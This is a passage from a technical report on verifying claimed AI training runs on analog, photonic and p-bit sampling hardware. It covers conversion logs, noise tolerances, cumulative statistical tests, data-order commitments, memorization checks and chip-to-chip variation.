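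The team tested the design on an array of phase-change devices by training a digit classifier with 198,760 weights. It reached 97.73 percent accuracy, 0.57 percentage points below digital training. After each example that triggered an update, the team read several thousand devices and used the readings as weights for the next example. All other calculations were digital, so a log of the readings would have been enough to replay the training. The log would have taken about 12 gigabytes for 30 passes through 60,000 images, at one byte per reading. In a finished product, the array itself would do the multiplications, so the readings would no longer capture all the noise.

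Fully analog chains leave even less to record, but designers have a strong reason to build them. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion can take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself. An ideal accelerator would therefore digitize only the final output. This design is harder to use for training, because mismatched analog devices cause errors in the gradients. Computing the activations and their derivatives digitally reduces those errors but requires converters between every pair of layers, and a conversion log depends on the same converters.

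Better analog circuits could remove that requirement. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) proposes a circuit that obtains the gradient by running a second time with the error as its input. So far, the evidence comes from transistor-level simulations. If large machines worked this way, a verifier could log the measured gradients but not the steps that led to them.

### Showing where the log came from

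A prover could do the multiplications on undeclared GPUs, add artificial noise of the right size, and submit the results as a conversion log. The log would pass every check on the products and updates. The declared training would have taken place, but the analog chips that supposedly did it would have been free for other work.

The chip should therefore hash the converter outputs before the prover can replace them. A network tap is too far from the converters to record these outputs. On the chip by Le Gallo and colleagues, for example, they go straight to a digital unit in the same core, and only processed values travel further. The hashing circuit would have to be part of the chip and have a key to sign its hashes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar role for "guarantee processors", which would issue verifiable receipts for the data a device processed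 and what it did with that data.

The verifier would then have to trust that circuit. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid any processor that both sides must trust. They cite a survey that found that no single technique is enough to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture. The log might provide some independent evidence, since a chip's fixed errors should appear in its outputs.

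## How much deviation a wide tolerance lets through

Without a conversion log, the verifier needs a tolerance wide enough to accept the chip's normal noise, so a false record that deviates by no more than that noise will usually pass too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that researchers have forged tolerance-based training proofs even on digital hardware.

### The room in one segment

In the earlier example with digital weights, every update has length *u* and a random error of 10 percent, and the two machines differ by 2 percent in bias. After 100 steps, two honest results are typically 2.4*u* apart. In a model with many weights, a deviation is usually at right angles to the noise, so the squares of their lengths add. If the verifier tolerates three times the honest distance, a deviation 2.8 times that distance still passes, because √(1² + 2.8²) is just under 3.

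The table shows how much deviation the tolerance lets through at different segment lengths. The last column assumes that the prover uses all of this deviation in every segment and always pushes the weights in the same direction.

| Steps per segment | Room for deviation | Compared with movement, random directions | Compared with movement, aligned updates | Total over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
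| 1 | 0.40*u* | 40% | 40% | 4,000*u* |
| 100 | 6.9*u* | 69% | 6.9% | 690*u* |
| 1,000 | 58*u* | 183% | 5.8% | 580*u* |

If the random error and the bias were both ten times smaller, all of these figures would be ten times smaller too. Shortening the segments reduces how far the prover can deviate in each one, but the verifier starts each rerun from the recorded weights, so the prover can deviate by that amount again in every segment.

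The deviation that the tolerance allows can also be expressed as an amount of undeclared training data. Suppose such data makes up a fraction *f* of every batch, and its gradient is as long as the declared gradient but points in an unrelated direction. Each update then changes by 1.4*fu*, where *u* is the length of an update. Over 100 aligned updates, the changes add up to 140*fu*, so a run with about 5 percent undeclared data would pass. If the updates point in random directions, the changes partly cancel, and a run could pass with about half of each batch undeclared.

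*OVIG* tested on GPUs how segment length affects a dishonest provider's ability to change chosen answers of a model without exceeding the verifier's tolerance. When the verifier limited the L2 distance between weights, the provider never succeeded on Qwen3-4B with one-step segments. It succeeded 13 percent of the time with 100-step segments, 31 percent with 400 steps and every time with 2,000. *OVIG*'s own check computes gradients at both the recorded and the recomputed weights and limits the whole distribution of differences between those gradients. The provider never succeeded against this check at any length tested.

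It's unclear how much of that advantage would remain on analog hardware. *OVIG* also tested simpler deviations, such as skipping a tenth of each batch. Across 16 combinations of model and deviation, the gradient differences averaged between about 720 and 2.4 million times the tolerance. A 1 percent analog error is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the typical GPU differences that Yao and colleagues measured. If the tolerance had to be 10,000 times larger, the average difference would fall within it for six of the 16 combinations. The check might still catch some of those deviations, because it rejects a segment if any part of the distribution is too large.

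### Testing segments together

Suppose the verifier reduces each segment to one number, such as the residual in a suspected direction, and tolerates four standard deviations of noise. If a false record shifts that number by one standard deviation, the segment passes 99.9 percent of the time, and 100 such segments all pass 87 percent of the time.

The verifier can instead add up the 100 numbers. The shifts add up to 100, while independent noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only √100 = 10. The total is therefore ten standard deviations from what an honest run would give. In general, a shift of *δ* standard deviations in each of *m* segments gives a score of

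*δ*√*m*

With a threshold of four standard deviations, the verifier needs about 32 segments to catch a shift of one standard deviation 95 percent of the time, and about 3,200 to catch a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at the same rate. The prover can still hide some deviation, but the total it can hide now grows with the square root of the number of checked segments instead of in proportion to it.

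The verifier can do this without knowing the direction of the shift, by adding up the residuals of each weight across all segments before squaring them:

*T* = Σᵢ (Σₛ *r*ᵢₛ)² / (*mσ*ᵢ²)

Here *r*ᵢₛ is the residual of weight *i* in segment *s*. In the earlier example with a million slightly shifted weights, adding the chi-square scores of 300 segments gave 31. If the shift is the same in every segment, adding the residuals first gives about 530. This method is also less sensitive to calibration errors. Underestimating the noise by 0.2 percent adds 2.8 to an honest run's score, versus 49 when the verifier adds the segments' scores.

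If the deviation points in a different direction in each segment, adding the residuals before scoring them doesn't help, and the verifier should score each segment separately and add the scores. But such deviations partly cancel in the weights, so they move the model less.

A lasting hardware bias looks like a deliberate shift. A bias of a tenth of a standard deviation takes an honest run past the threshold of four after 1,600 segments. The verifier can reduce this problem by running trusted segments on the same chip and subtracting their average error. The trusted segments are noisy too, so with 100 trusted and 100 tested segments, the score for a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10 to 7.1. Slow temperature changes can also make the errors in different segments correlated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.01, the same shift never scores above 10, however many segments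 the verifier checks.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. At large plants that reprocess spent fuel, even the most optimistic accounting methods are unlikely to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to Frey, Bakel and colleagues, in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*. One method for accumulating evidence over time is the cumulative sum test, which *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies to simultaneous streams of measurements. After each new measurement *x*, the score changes to

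*S* ← max(0, *S* + log(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)))

where *f*₀ is the distribution of honest measurements and *f*₁ the distribution after a violation begins. For a shift of one standard deviation in normal noise, the added term is *x* − 0.5. An honest run keeps pulling the score back to zero, while a shifted run raises it by 0.5 per segment on average. With a threshold of 10, the test catches the shift after about 20 segments and gives a false alarm roughly once in 140,000 honest ones.

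The cumulative sum is suited to catching a prover that starts cheating partway through a run. If only the last 100 of 600 segments are shifted, the plain sum scores 4.1, because noise from the 500 honest segments dilutes the evidence. The cumulative sum instead resets during the honest part. Its main difficulty is that the verifier has to estimate the distribution after the violation, *f*₁, in advance.

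### Committing to the starting weights and data order

Joint tests compare a record with its declared data, but a prover might look for other data that fits the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to rule this out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call their goal proof-of-training-data, which is stricter than proof-of-learning because it allows for a prover who uses more computation on a false record than the original training took.

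Their first defense takes away the prover's choice of starting weights and data order. The prover hashes every training example and combines the hashes into a seed:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *s*_rand)

Here *H* is the hash function, the *d*s are the examples, and *s*_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover picks so it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random number generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. The prover therefore has to fix its data before it knows what weights the model will have when it trains on each example, so it can't design an example to push particular weights in a particular direction.

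Analog noise doesn't affect the hashes or the order. The verifier can also check the starting weights exactly if the master copy is digital, but needs a tolerance for them if they are stored in analog devices.

### Testing what a checkpoint has memorized

The second defense checks whether a checkpoint was really trained on the data declared for it. Choi and colleagues define the memorization of an example *d* by weights *W* as the average loss on held-out data minus the loss on *d*:

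*M*(*d*, *W*) = average validation loss − *L*(*d*, *W*)

If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on an example is 3.0, the memorization of that example is 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that memorization tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example and then fades. They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested it on models from *Pythia* (2023), a suite published with its exact data order.

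To test the order, the verifier samples examples from a segment and counts how many had a larger increase in memorization during that segment than the median training example. If the order is wrong, about half should. A count of 60 out of 100 is only two standard deviations above chance, but the same count at all 18 checkpoints gives a combined result 8.5 standard deviations above chance.

A related test estimates how much declared data the prover skipped. It sets a threshold that the memorization gains of a tenth of held-out examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below the threshold too. If only 1 percent of a segment's declared examples fall below it, the prover skipped at most about 10 percent of them. When the order and skipping tests use 1 percent of the training data, they require losses for about 4 percent as many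 examples as the training run. A loss takes about a third as much computation as a training update, so the tests take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

These tests can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have it. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent computer code to the training data for one segment of GPT-2's training, the memorization test didn't detect the change, but re-executing the segment did. Analog noise weakens re-execution more than any other check, so it makes such data harder to detect.

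Later work supports the memorization effect but not its use as a complete check:

- *Pythia* had found that training order had little effect on which sequences a model could recite word for word. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that language models do retain a detectable trace of the order. Recitation is a cruder measure than the small differences in loss that Choi and colleagues used.
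- *OVIG* adapted the memorization test to fine-tuning. A provider that had to pass it still changed 86 percent of the chosen answers, the same share as with no check at all.
- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also found the test unreliable for added data. In their own scheme, the prover hashes a compressed version of the weights at every update and replays a random 1 percent of updates. This catches a run with 300 false updates about 95 percent of the time and added at most 19 percent to the training time of a model with 2 billion weights. But the guarantee assumes that an honest update replays correctly, which on an analog machine would require a conversion log.

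If the verifier suspects that the model was trained on particular forbidden texts, it can test for them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test whose false-alarm rate the verifier chooses in advance. The test compares how likely the model is to generate a suspected text with how likely it is to generate similar texts from outside the training data. For a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the verifier needs at least 99 comparison texts. With exactly 99, it flags the suspected text only if the model is more likely to generate that text than any of the comparison texts.

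Memorization tests should tolerate analog noise better than a comparison of weights does. The verifier computes the losses on a digital machine, so the noise matters only through its effect on the checkpoint. If noisy training or noisy readings reduced the share of examples above the median from 60 percent to 52, the verifier would need about 10,000 examples instead of 400 for a result four standard deviations above chance. That would still take little compute relative to a large run. There appear to be no published measurements of the memorization effect in models trained on analog hardware. Even on digital hardware, the effect was weaker in the smallest model and near the end of training.

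Nguyen and colleagues also tested checks that look only at gradient statistics reported by the prover. If the prover fakes part of the run and reports copied statistics, these checks do little better than chance. A randomly chosen faked run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one at most 56 percent of the time.

### More constraints on the transcript

Baker and colleagues list further conditions that an honest transcript should meet. The table shows some of them and how analog hardware would likely affect each one.

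| Constraint | How the verifier checks it | On analog hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Little spare computing power | Compares chip-hours with the declared work | Needs new estimates of how efficiently the chips run |
| Replicable activations and gradients | Recomputes values inside the network | They match only within the noise, unless the prover keeps a conversion log |
| Production in a given order | Supplies a random value that later outputs must depend on | Works for digital records |
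| No sudden jumps between checkpoints | Measures the distance between them | Write noise can hide jumps in analog weights |
| Normal improvement during training | Compares losses with scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and data | Needs curves fitted to analog training |
| Updates that follow gradient descent | Inspects the code and recomputes updates | Works for digital updates, but analog devices don't follow the formula exactly |

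To limit spare computing power, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which estimates the chip-hours that the declared work explains as

declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. If the verifier assumes 60 percent but the prover can reach 70, the prover can finish the declared work in six sevenths of the expected time and use the remaining seventh for something else. If the verifier assumes 70 percent and an honest prover reaches only 60, a seventh of its chip-hours look unexplained. Choosing a tolerance involves the same trade-off, and analog companies' performance claims make it harder to know the right utilization figure.

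Online reinforcement learning weakens several of these constraints, since the prover can't commit to answers that the model hasn't written yet. Choi and colleagues suggest using a new seed for each batch of data if the prover receives large batches one at a time. In reinforcement learning, this could fix the order in which the model trains on each round of answers. But the prover knows the current weights when it produces those answers, which the original commitment was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the prover generated the data, which is harder on analog hardware because rerunning the model may not reproduce the same answers.

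### False accusations and missed violations

A verifier can always miss fewer violations by accepting more false alarms. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) sets targets of at most 5 percent false alarms and 10 percent misses. Suppose a verifier of AI training just meets the same targets, and 10 of 1,000 training runs are falsely declared. It would flag 9 of those runs and about 50 honest ones, so an accusation based on the test alone would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

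Reducing false alarms to 0.1 percent would leave about one honest run among the ten flagged. Under the joint test, this takes about 2.2 times as many segments for the same rate of misses. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would take 20 segments instead of 9, and detecting a shift a tenth of that size would take about 1,900 instead of 860. A verifier could use a low threshold to decide which runs to examine further and a much higher one before accusing anyone.

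### What remains unproved

Nobody has proved that these defenses together rule out a false transcript, even on digital hardware. Choi and colleagues describe their defenses as heuristics that miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor.

Choi and colleagues also make only an informal case for random starting weights. A model with a single linear layer can end near the same weights from any start, so fixing the start adds no protection. In deeper networks, reordering the *b* neurons in a hidden layer gives different weights that compute the same function, and there are *b*! possible orderings. If the corresponding final weights are far apart, a random start is very unlikely to lead to one particular set. Choi and colleagues leave open when the sets are far enough apart. A wider tolerance makes this separation harder to show, because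 more of the sets would count as a match.

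## Verifying hardware that computes by random sampling

The analog chips in the earlier sections are meant to return a particular number, but noise makes the result inexact. Other chips are random by design and return samples from a probability distribution that the user programs. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes the company's own hardware this way. No single sample is correct or incorrect, so a verifier has to check whether many samples fit the claimed distribution.

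### Probabilistic bits

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that switches at random between −1 and +1. Its input *I* sets the odds:

*P*(+1) = (1 + tanh *I*)/2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so an input of 0 gives +1 half the time, an input of 0.5 gives it 73 percent of the time, and an input of 2 gives it 98 percent of the time. In a network, each p-bit's input depends on the current states of its neighbors. Chowdhury, Grimaldi and colleagues (2023), in *A full-stack view of probabilistic computing with p-bits*, write it as

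*I*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*m*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ

Here *m*ⱼ is the state of neighbor *j*, *W*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between the two p-bits, and *h*ᵢ is a fixed bias. If the couplings are the same in both directions, every state of the network has an energy:

*E* = −Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ − Σ *h*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

The first sum counts each pair once. When the p-bits update one after another for long enough, the network visits each state with probability proportional to e^(−*E*). This is the Boltzmann distribution, and the updating procedure is called Gibbs sampling.

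For example, two p-bits with a coupling of 0.5 and no biases have an energy of −0.5 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. The formula gives each of the two agreeing states a probability of 36.6 percent and each of the two disagreeing states 13.4 percent. The chip samples from this distribution by updating the p-bits repeatedly, without calculating these probabilities. If the second p-bit is at +1, the first has an input of 0.5 and becomes +1 with a probability of 73 percent. The second then responds to the first, and over many updates the two agree 73 percent of the time.

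Chowdhury and colleagues report that a p-bit built from digital logic takes tens of thousands of transistors. Tiny magnets that flip at room temperature would take far less space. Tohoku University's *Spintronics P-Computer Ready for Scale-up* (2026) describes a magnetic p-bit intended to replace hand-assembled prototypes. For now, the large machines are digital. In *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), Aadit, Zhang and colleagues connected 18 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) into a machine that makes a trillion p-bit updates per second.

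### Thermodynamic chips and photonic Bayesian networks

Thermodynamic computing samples using random physical fluctuations. Extropic's p-bits get their randomness from noise in ordinary transistors. Tests of the company's first chip, X0, showed in 2025 that Extropic's models of that noise were largely correct, but Extropic (2025) called the chip too small to be commercially useful. The successor, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbors. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), it samples at more than 50 megahertz and uses less than a watt. Extropic has finished the design and plans early access in 2027.

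The case for such chips still rests largely on simulation. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* that Extropic's approach could generate simple images of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. They measured the circuit that produces random bits and simulated the rest of the machine.

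Normal Computing, another company, uses continuously varying voltages. It finished the design of its CN101 chip in June 2025 and ran the first successful test that August. ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026) calls this an early signal and leaves open how far the approach can scale. Normal Computing's *NORMAL ASICs* says the chip has yet to be benchmarked.

A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. It processes the same input many times with freshly drawn weights, and the spread of the outputs shows how uncertain it is. *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (2024) describes a photonic crossbar that draws 70.4 billion samples per second from a light source with naturally fluctuating brightness. Fluctuations in the light encode the variance the network needs. A verifier would check the mean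 and variance of the outputs for a given input. If the outputs are normally distributed and independent, detecting a 1 percent error in the variance at four standard deviations takes 320,000 samples, which this device produces in about 5 microseconds.

Sampling chips may also share work with GPUs. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) proposes this for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A GPU would evaluate the neural network and p-bits would perform the random steps. A verifier could recompute the GPU's share as usual and would need statistical tests only for the samples.

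### Training from sampled averages

To train a network of p-bits, the developer compares how often pairs of bits agree in the data with how often they agree in the chip's samples. Each coupling then changes by

*W*ᵢⱼ ← *W*ᵢⱼ + *η*(⟨*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ⟩_data − ⟨*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ⟩_model)

The angle brackets stand for averages, and *η* is again the learning rate. Suppose two bits agree in 90 percent of the training examples, so their average product is 0.8. If the network's coupling between them is 0.5, its average product is 0.46. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the coupling to 0.534. The coupling stops rising at about 1.10, where the network's average product is also 0.8.

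Most networks also have hidden p-bits that don't correspond to anything in the data. Jelinčič and colleagues therefore sample twice for every training update. They first hold the data bits at a training example while the hidden bits vary, then let both vary. They use the difference between the two sets of averages as the gradient. Each average comes from about 1,000 rounds of updating every p-bit.

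Averages over a limited number of samples are never exact. In the two-bit example, 1,000 independent samples give a typical error of 0.028 in the model's average, which is 8 percent of the difference that drives the update. Two honest runs would therefore give different results even on perfect hardware, and only more samples can bring the results closer together. As with analog noise, the error makes up a growing share of each update late in training.

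If the prover logs the samples, a verifier can recompute the averages and the update exactly, but it still has to check whether the samples came from the declared network.

### Comparing averages and moments

Distributions with known moments, such as the mean and variance, are the easiest to check. In *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications*, Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues (2023) describe an early Normal Computing machine they built from eight coupled circuits driven by random currents. Once the circuits settle, their voltages follow a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the capacitance matrix. A user can therefore invert a matrix by setting the capacitances to represent it and measuring how the voltages vary together.

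Melanson and colleagues compared the samples' covariance, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) with those of the target distribution. The errors fell as the number of samples grew. In the matrix inversions, they leveled off above zero, probably because the capacitors differed slightly from their nominal values. Three boards of the same design gave similar results after 12,000 samples each. With that many independent samples, chance alone causes an error of about 1.3 percent in each variance, so a verifier would need more samples to detect a smaller hardware error.

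For a single p-bit, the cost of the test is easy to calculate. Suppose a p-bit should be at +1 half the time and the verifier wants to detect a shift of 0.01, to 0.51 or 0.49. The observed fraction in *n* independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. For the shift to equal four standard deviations,

*n* = (4 × 0.5/0.01)² = 40,000

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many samples. The random-bit circuit that Jelinčič and colleagues measured takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce an output mostly unrelated to the previous one. Reading it every 500 nanoseconds reduces the correlation between successive readings to below 1 percent, and 40,000 readings take 20 milliseconds.

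In a network, successive samples usually resemble each other for much longer. If neighboring samples have a correlation of *ρ* and the correlation fades exponentially, *n* samples are worth only

*n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the verifier needs 760,000 samples instead of 40,000.

Most networks have no simple formula for their averages, so the verifier can run a two-sample test instead. This compares the chip's samples with those of a trusted digital sampler programmed with the same couplings. Both sets contain sampling error, so detecting the 0.01 shift takes 80,000 independent samples in each. The verifier can compare single averages, pair averages, or the distribution of energies, but it will detect differences only in the quantities it compares.

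Even two digital samplers don't match perfectly. Aadit and colleagues compared how quickly their six-chip machine and a GPU approached the lowest possible energy in a standard physics problem. To reduce the remaining energy tenfold, the GPU needed about 5,200 times as many rounds of updates, and the six-chip machine, on a slow setting, needed about 6,200 times as many. They attribute the gap to their machine's simpler random numbers and less precise arithmetic. A verifier would have to allow for gaps of this size without accepting larger ones.

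### Testing each bit given its neighbors

A local test checks the update rule for individual p-bits rather than the behavior of the whole network. The verifier records a p-bit's new state and the states of its neighbors at that moment, calculates the input *I* from the neighbors' states, and compares the fraction of +1s with (1 + tanh *I*)/2. The test doesn't need a trusted sampler, and the work per p-bit doesn't depend on the size of the network. It remains valid when successive network states are correlated, as long as every update uses fresh randomness.

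Testing many p-bits requires a higher threshold. On a chip the size of Z1, about 17 p-bits would deviate by more than four standard deviations by chance. At a threshold of six standard deviations, the chance of any false alarm is about 0.05 percent, and detecting a shift of 0.01 takes 90,000 updates of each p-bit. If the verifier suspects that all the p-bits share the same shift, it can pool their updates, and one update of each p-bit is more than enough.

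The same approach works for continuous values. In *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, Chao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a machine whose nodes take values between 0 and 1. Each node draws its next value from a distribution set by its neighbors, often a bell curve cut off at both ends. For each recorded value, the verifier can calculate the probability of drawing a smaller one. If the node works correctly, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Chao and colleagues warn that limited precision, correlated random numbers and errors in a lookup table can distort the distribution.

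Small errors in individual p-bits can greatly distort the network's output. Suppose 100 p-bits are coupled so strongly that they nearly always agree, and all +1 should be as likely as all −1. A shift of 0.01 in each p-bit's probability of being +1 corresponds to an unwanted bias of about 0.02 in its input. These biases add up across the network and make all +1 about 55 times as likely as all −1. The verifier therefore has to set the tolerance for each p-bit according to how strongly the p-bits influence each other.

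### What correct local behavior leaves unproved

Even if every p-bit follows its rule perfectly, the network can produce the wrong distribution, for example because of when the p-bits update. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the order of updates doesn't matter as long as connected p-bits don't update simultaneously. If the two p-bits with a coupling of 0.5 always update at the same moment, each responds correctly to the other's previous state, but in the long run they agree only 50 percent of the time instead of 73 percent.

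Aadit and colleagues saw a related effect in their six-chip machine. When they disconnected the chips, each chip's results stayed the same at every clock speed they tried. When the chips were connected and running at a high clock speed, each chip often used outdated information about its neighbors. Reducing the remaining energy tenfold then took about 23,000 times as many rounds, compared with 6,200 times as many at the low clock speed.

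Another cause is slow mixing, which means that a network takes many updates to move between its likely states. Suppose two p-bits have a coupling of 5 and both start at +1. They should spend equal time at +1 and at −1, but a p-bit goes against its neighbor only about once in 22,000 updates. After 1,000 updates, about 96 percent of runs will not have left the starting state, even though every update followed the rule.

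Jelinčič and colleagues watch for slow mixing by measuring how strongly samples correlate with those taken one gradient estimate earlier. A correlation near 1 means the network has barely moved and the gradient is unreliable. In their simulations of a single large network, this correlation rose during training until the generated images got worse. Splitting the task among a chain of simpler networks, and penalizing those that mixed slowly, kept the correlation low. But a low correlation doesn't prove good mixing, because samples can vary quickly within one group of states and never reach another. The verifier can also start the network from very different states and test whether the results agree.

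A prover can avoid part of this problem by claiming only that it ran a certain number of updates from a certain starting state. The trusted sampler can then do the same, and the two results should agree whether or not the network has mixed. Some thermodynamic designs require this kind of claim anyway. Berkeley Lab (2026) describes networks that the user reads at a set time, without waiting for them to settle. A dishonest prover could save time and energy by running fewer updates than it claims. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) derives general limits on how accurate a thermodynamic computation can be for a given amount of time and energy.

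### Why a whole distribution is hard to test

A network of *n* p-bits has 2ⁿ states, so a verifier can't count how often each one occurs. Suppose a chip should return 100 independent fair bits, but a secret rule restricts it to a random-looking half of the possible samples. Every p-bit and every pair would still have the right averages. The first sign of the restriction would be that samples repeat too often, and repeats only start to appear after about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, samples. Collecting that many takes about eight months at 50 million samples per second. With 200 p-bits, repeats only start to appear after about 10³⁰ samples.

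The test is much easier if the verifier can assume that the chip samples from a network with the declared connections and that only their strengths are in doubt. The averages of the single p-bits and the connected pairs then determine the whole distribution. A network of 10,000 p-bits with 16 neighbors each has 10,000 single averages and about 80,000 pair averages. But a dishonest prover can break this assumption, so the verifier needs evidence about how the chip works in addition to the samples.

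### Cross-entropy benchmarking of quantum computers

Quantum computing researchers already have experience with this problem. In 2019, Google ran random circuits on its 53-qubit Sycamore processor, which returned strings of 53 bits. A random circuit makes some strings more likely than others. For each string *x* that the processor returned, a classical computer can in principle calculate the probability *p*(*x*) that a perfect processor would have returned it. The cross-entropy score is

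*F* = 2ⁿ · (average of *p*(*x*)) − 1

where *n* is the number of qubits. Strings chosen uniformly at random score about 0, and those from a perfect processor score about 1. The sampling error is about 1/√*N* for *N* strings. Google's largest circuits scored about 0.002, and distinguishing that from 0 at four standard deviations takes about 4 million strings.

The score measures whether the processor favors the likely strings, not whether the whole distribution is correct. It can be read as the share of error-free runs only if errors make the output uniformly random. A device rigged to always return the single most likely string would score about 36, far above a perfect processor. Researchers later found classical algorithms that score above zero without simulating the full circuit.

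Checking became slow because the time needed to calculate *p*(*x*) generally grows exponentially with circuit size. For its hardest circuits, Google extrapolated scores from simplified versions. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to produce the same samples, but by 2022 researchers had done it in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. The amount of computation a verifier needs therefore depends on the best known classical algorithm, which can improve suddenly.

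P-bit networks are easier to check in one respect, because the verifier can quickly calculate the energy of any sample, and the difference in energy between two samples gives the ratio of their probabilities. To get the probability itself, the verifier would have to add up e^(−*E*) over all 2ⁿ states. It can instead compare the average energy with that of a trusted sampler, but it must reject averages that are too low as well as too high. Otherwise, a chip that always returned the lowest-energy state would score better than one that sampled correctly.

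### Seeded and physical randomness

Many of today's sampling machines get their randomness from a pseudorandom generator, a digital circuit that turns a starting value, or seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. If the rest of the machine is also digital, a verifier with the seed and settings can replay every sample and compare hashes. If a machine gets its randomness from physical noise instead, re-execution can't reproduce the samples, because the noise never repeats.

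| Machine | Source of randomness | What a verifier could replay |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous-value sampler (Chao and colleagues) | Pseudorandom generator | Every sample |
| 18-chip machine (Aadit and colleagues) | Pseudorandom generators, shared clock | Every sample, if the clock is slow enough for the circuits |
| Six-chip machine (Aadit and colleagues) | Pseudorandom generators, separate clocks | Every sample, but only with a record of when data passed between chips |
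| Eight-circuit machine (Melanson and colleagues) | Pseudorandom currents in analog circuits | The digital noise signal, but not the exact voltages |
| Z1 (Extropic) | Transistor noise | Only digital steps that use the samples |
| Photonic Bayesian network (*Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light*) | Chaotic light | Only digital steps that use the samples |

The entries in the last column are inferences from how the machines work, since none of these groups tested replay for verification. A seed isn't always enough to replay a run. On the eight-circuit machine, a verifier could recompute the noise signal from the seed, but the capacitors and the circuits' own noise would still affect the voltages.

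A prover that chooses its own seed can also try 1,000 seeds and keep the result it likes best. That result will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations better for it than average, and the replay will still match. To prevent this, the two sides can derive the seed from committed records, as in Choi and colleagues' scheme, except that the verifier chooses the random number after the commitment.

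With physical noise, the prover can do the same by drawing 1,000 batches of samples and discarding all but one. To prevent this, the chip itself would have to hash its outputs, as with a conversion log, and number the batches so that the verifier could notice missing ones. The prover could also generate the samples with a secret seed and claim that they came from physical noise. A good pseudorandom generator passes every practical statistical test, so the verifier can't rule this out from the samples alone.

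## Chip-to-chip variation as an obstacle and as a fingerprint

An analog chip has noise that changes at every operation, and it also has lasting flaws that no other chip shares. These flaws make it hard to repeat a run on a different chip, but they may also let a verifier recognize a particular chip.

### Weights fitted to one chip

Suppose a chip makes every product 3 percent too large, and it is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. Training settles on a weight of about 0.971, because 1.03 × 0.971 ≈ 1. A second chip of the same design makes every product 3 percent too small. It returns 0.942 with the trained weight, which is further from 1 than the 0.97 it would return with a weight of exactly 1.

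If a verifier reruns a late segment on the second chip, training will raise the weight toward 1.031 to correct for that chip's flaw. The prover's record won't contain this change, so an honest record would look false. The mismatch arises even if the master copy of the weights is digital and both sides start from identical numbers.

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for this situation in 2022. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes him as saying that the learned weights are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". Digital weights are immortal in this sense, because any compatible computer can run them. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton suggests that what one analog computer has learned could be transferred by training another to imitate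 its outputs, though this is slow. A verifier could copy a model this way, but the copy would not be evidence of how the prover trained the original.

Kleiner points out that "mortal computation" has two possible meanings. It may be an ordinary computation whose details no outsider fully knows, or it may depend on physical properties that no ordinary computation has. Replay is possible only in the first case, where a verifier that measured the chip well enough could repeat the computation except for its noise.

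Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derived how much harm the compensation does elsewhere. Let *ℓ*₀ be the average squared error when every chip uses the same uncorrected settings, and *f* the fraction of it that training on one chip can remove. For small flaws, the average errors are

(1 − *f*)*ℓ*₀ on the training chip, and (1 + *f*)*ℓ*₀ on other chips

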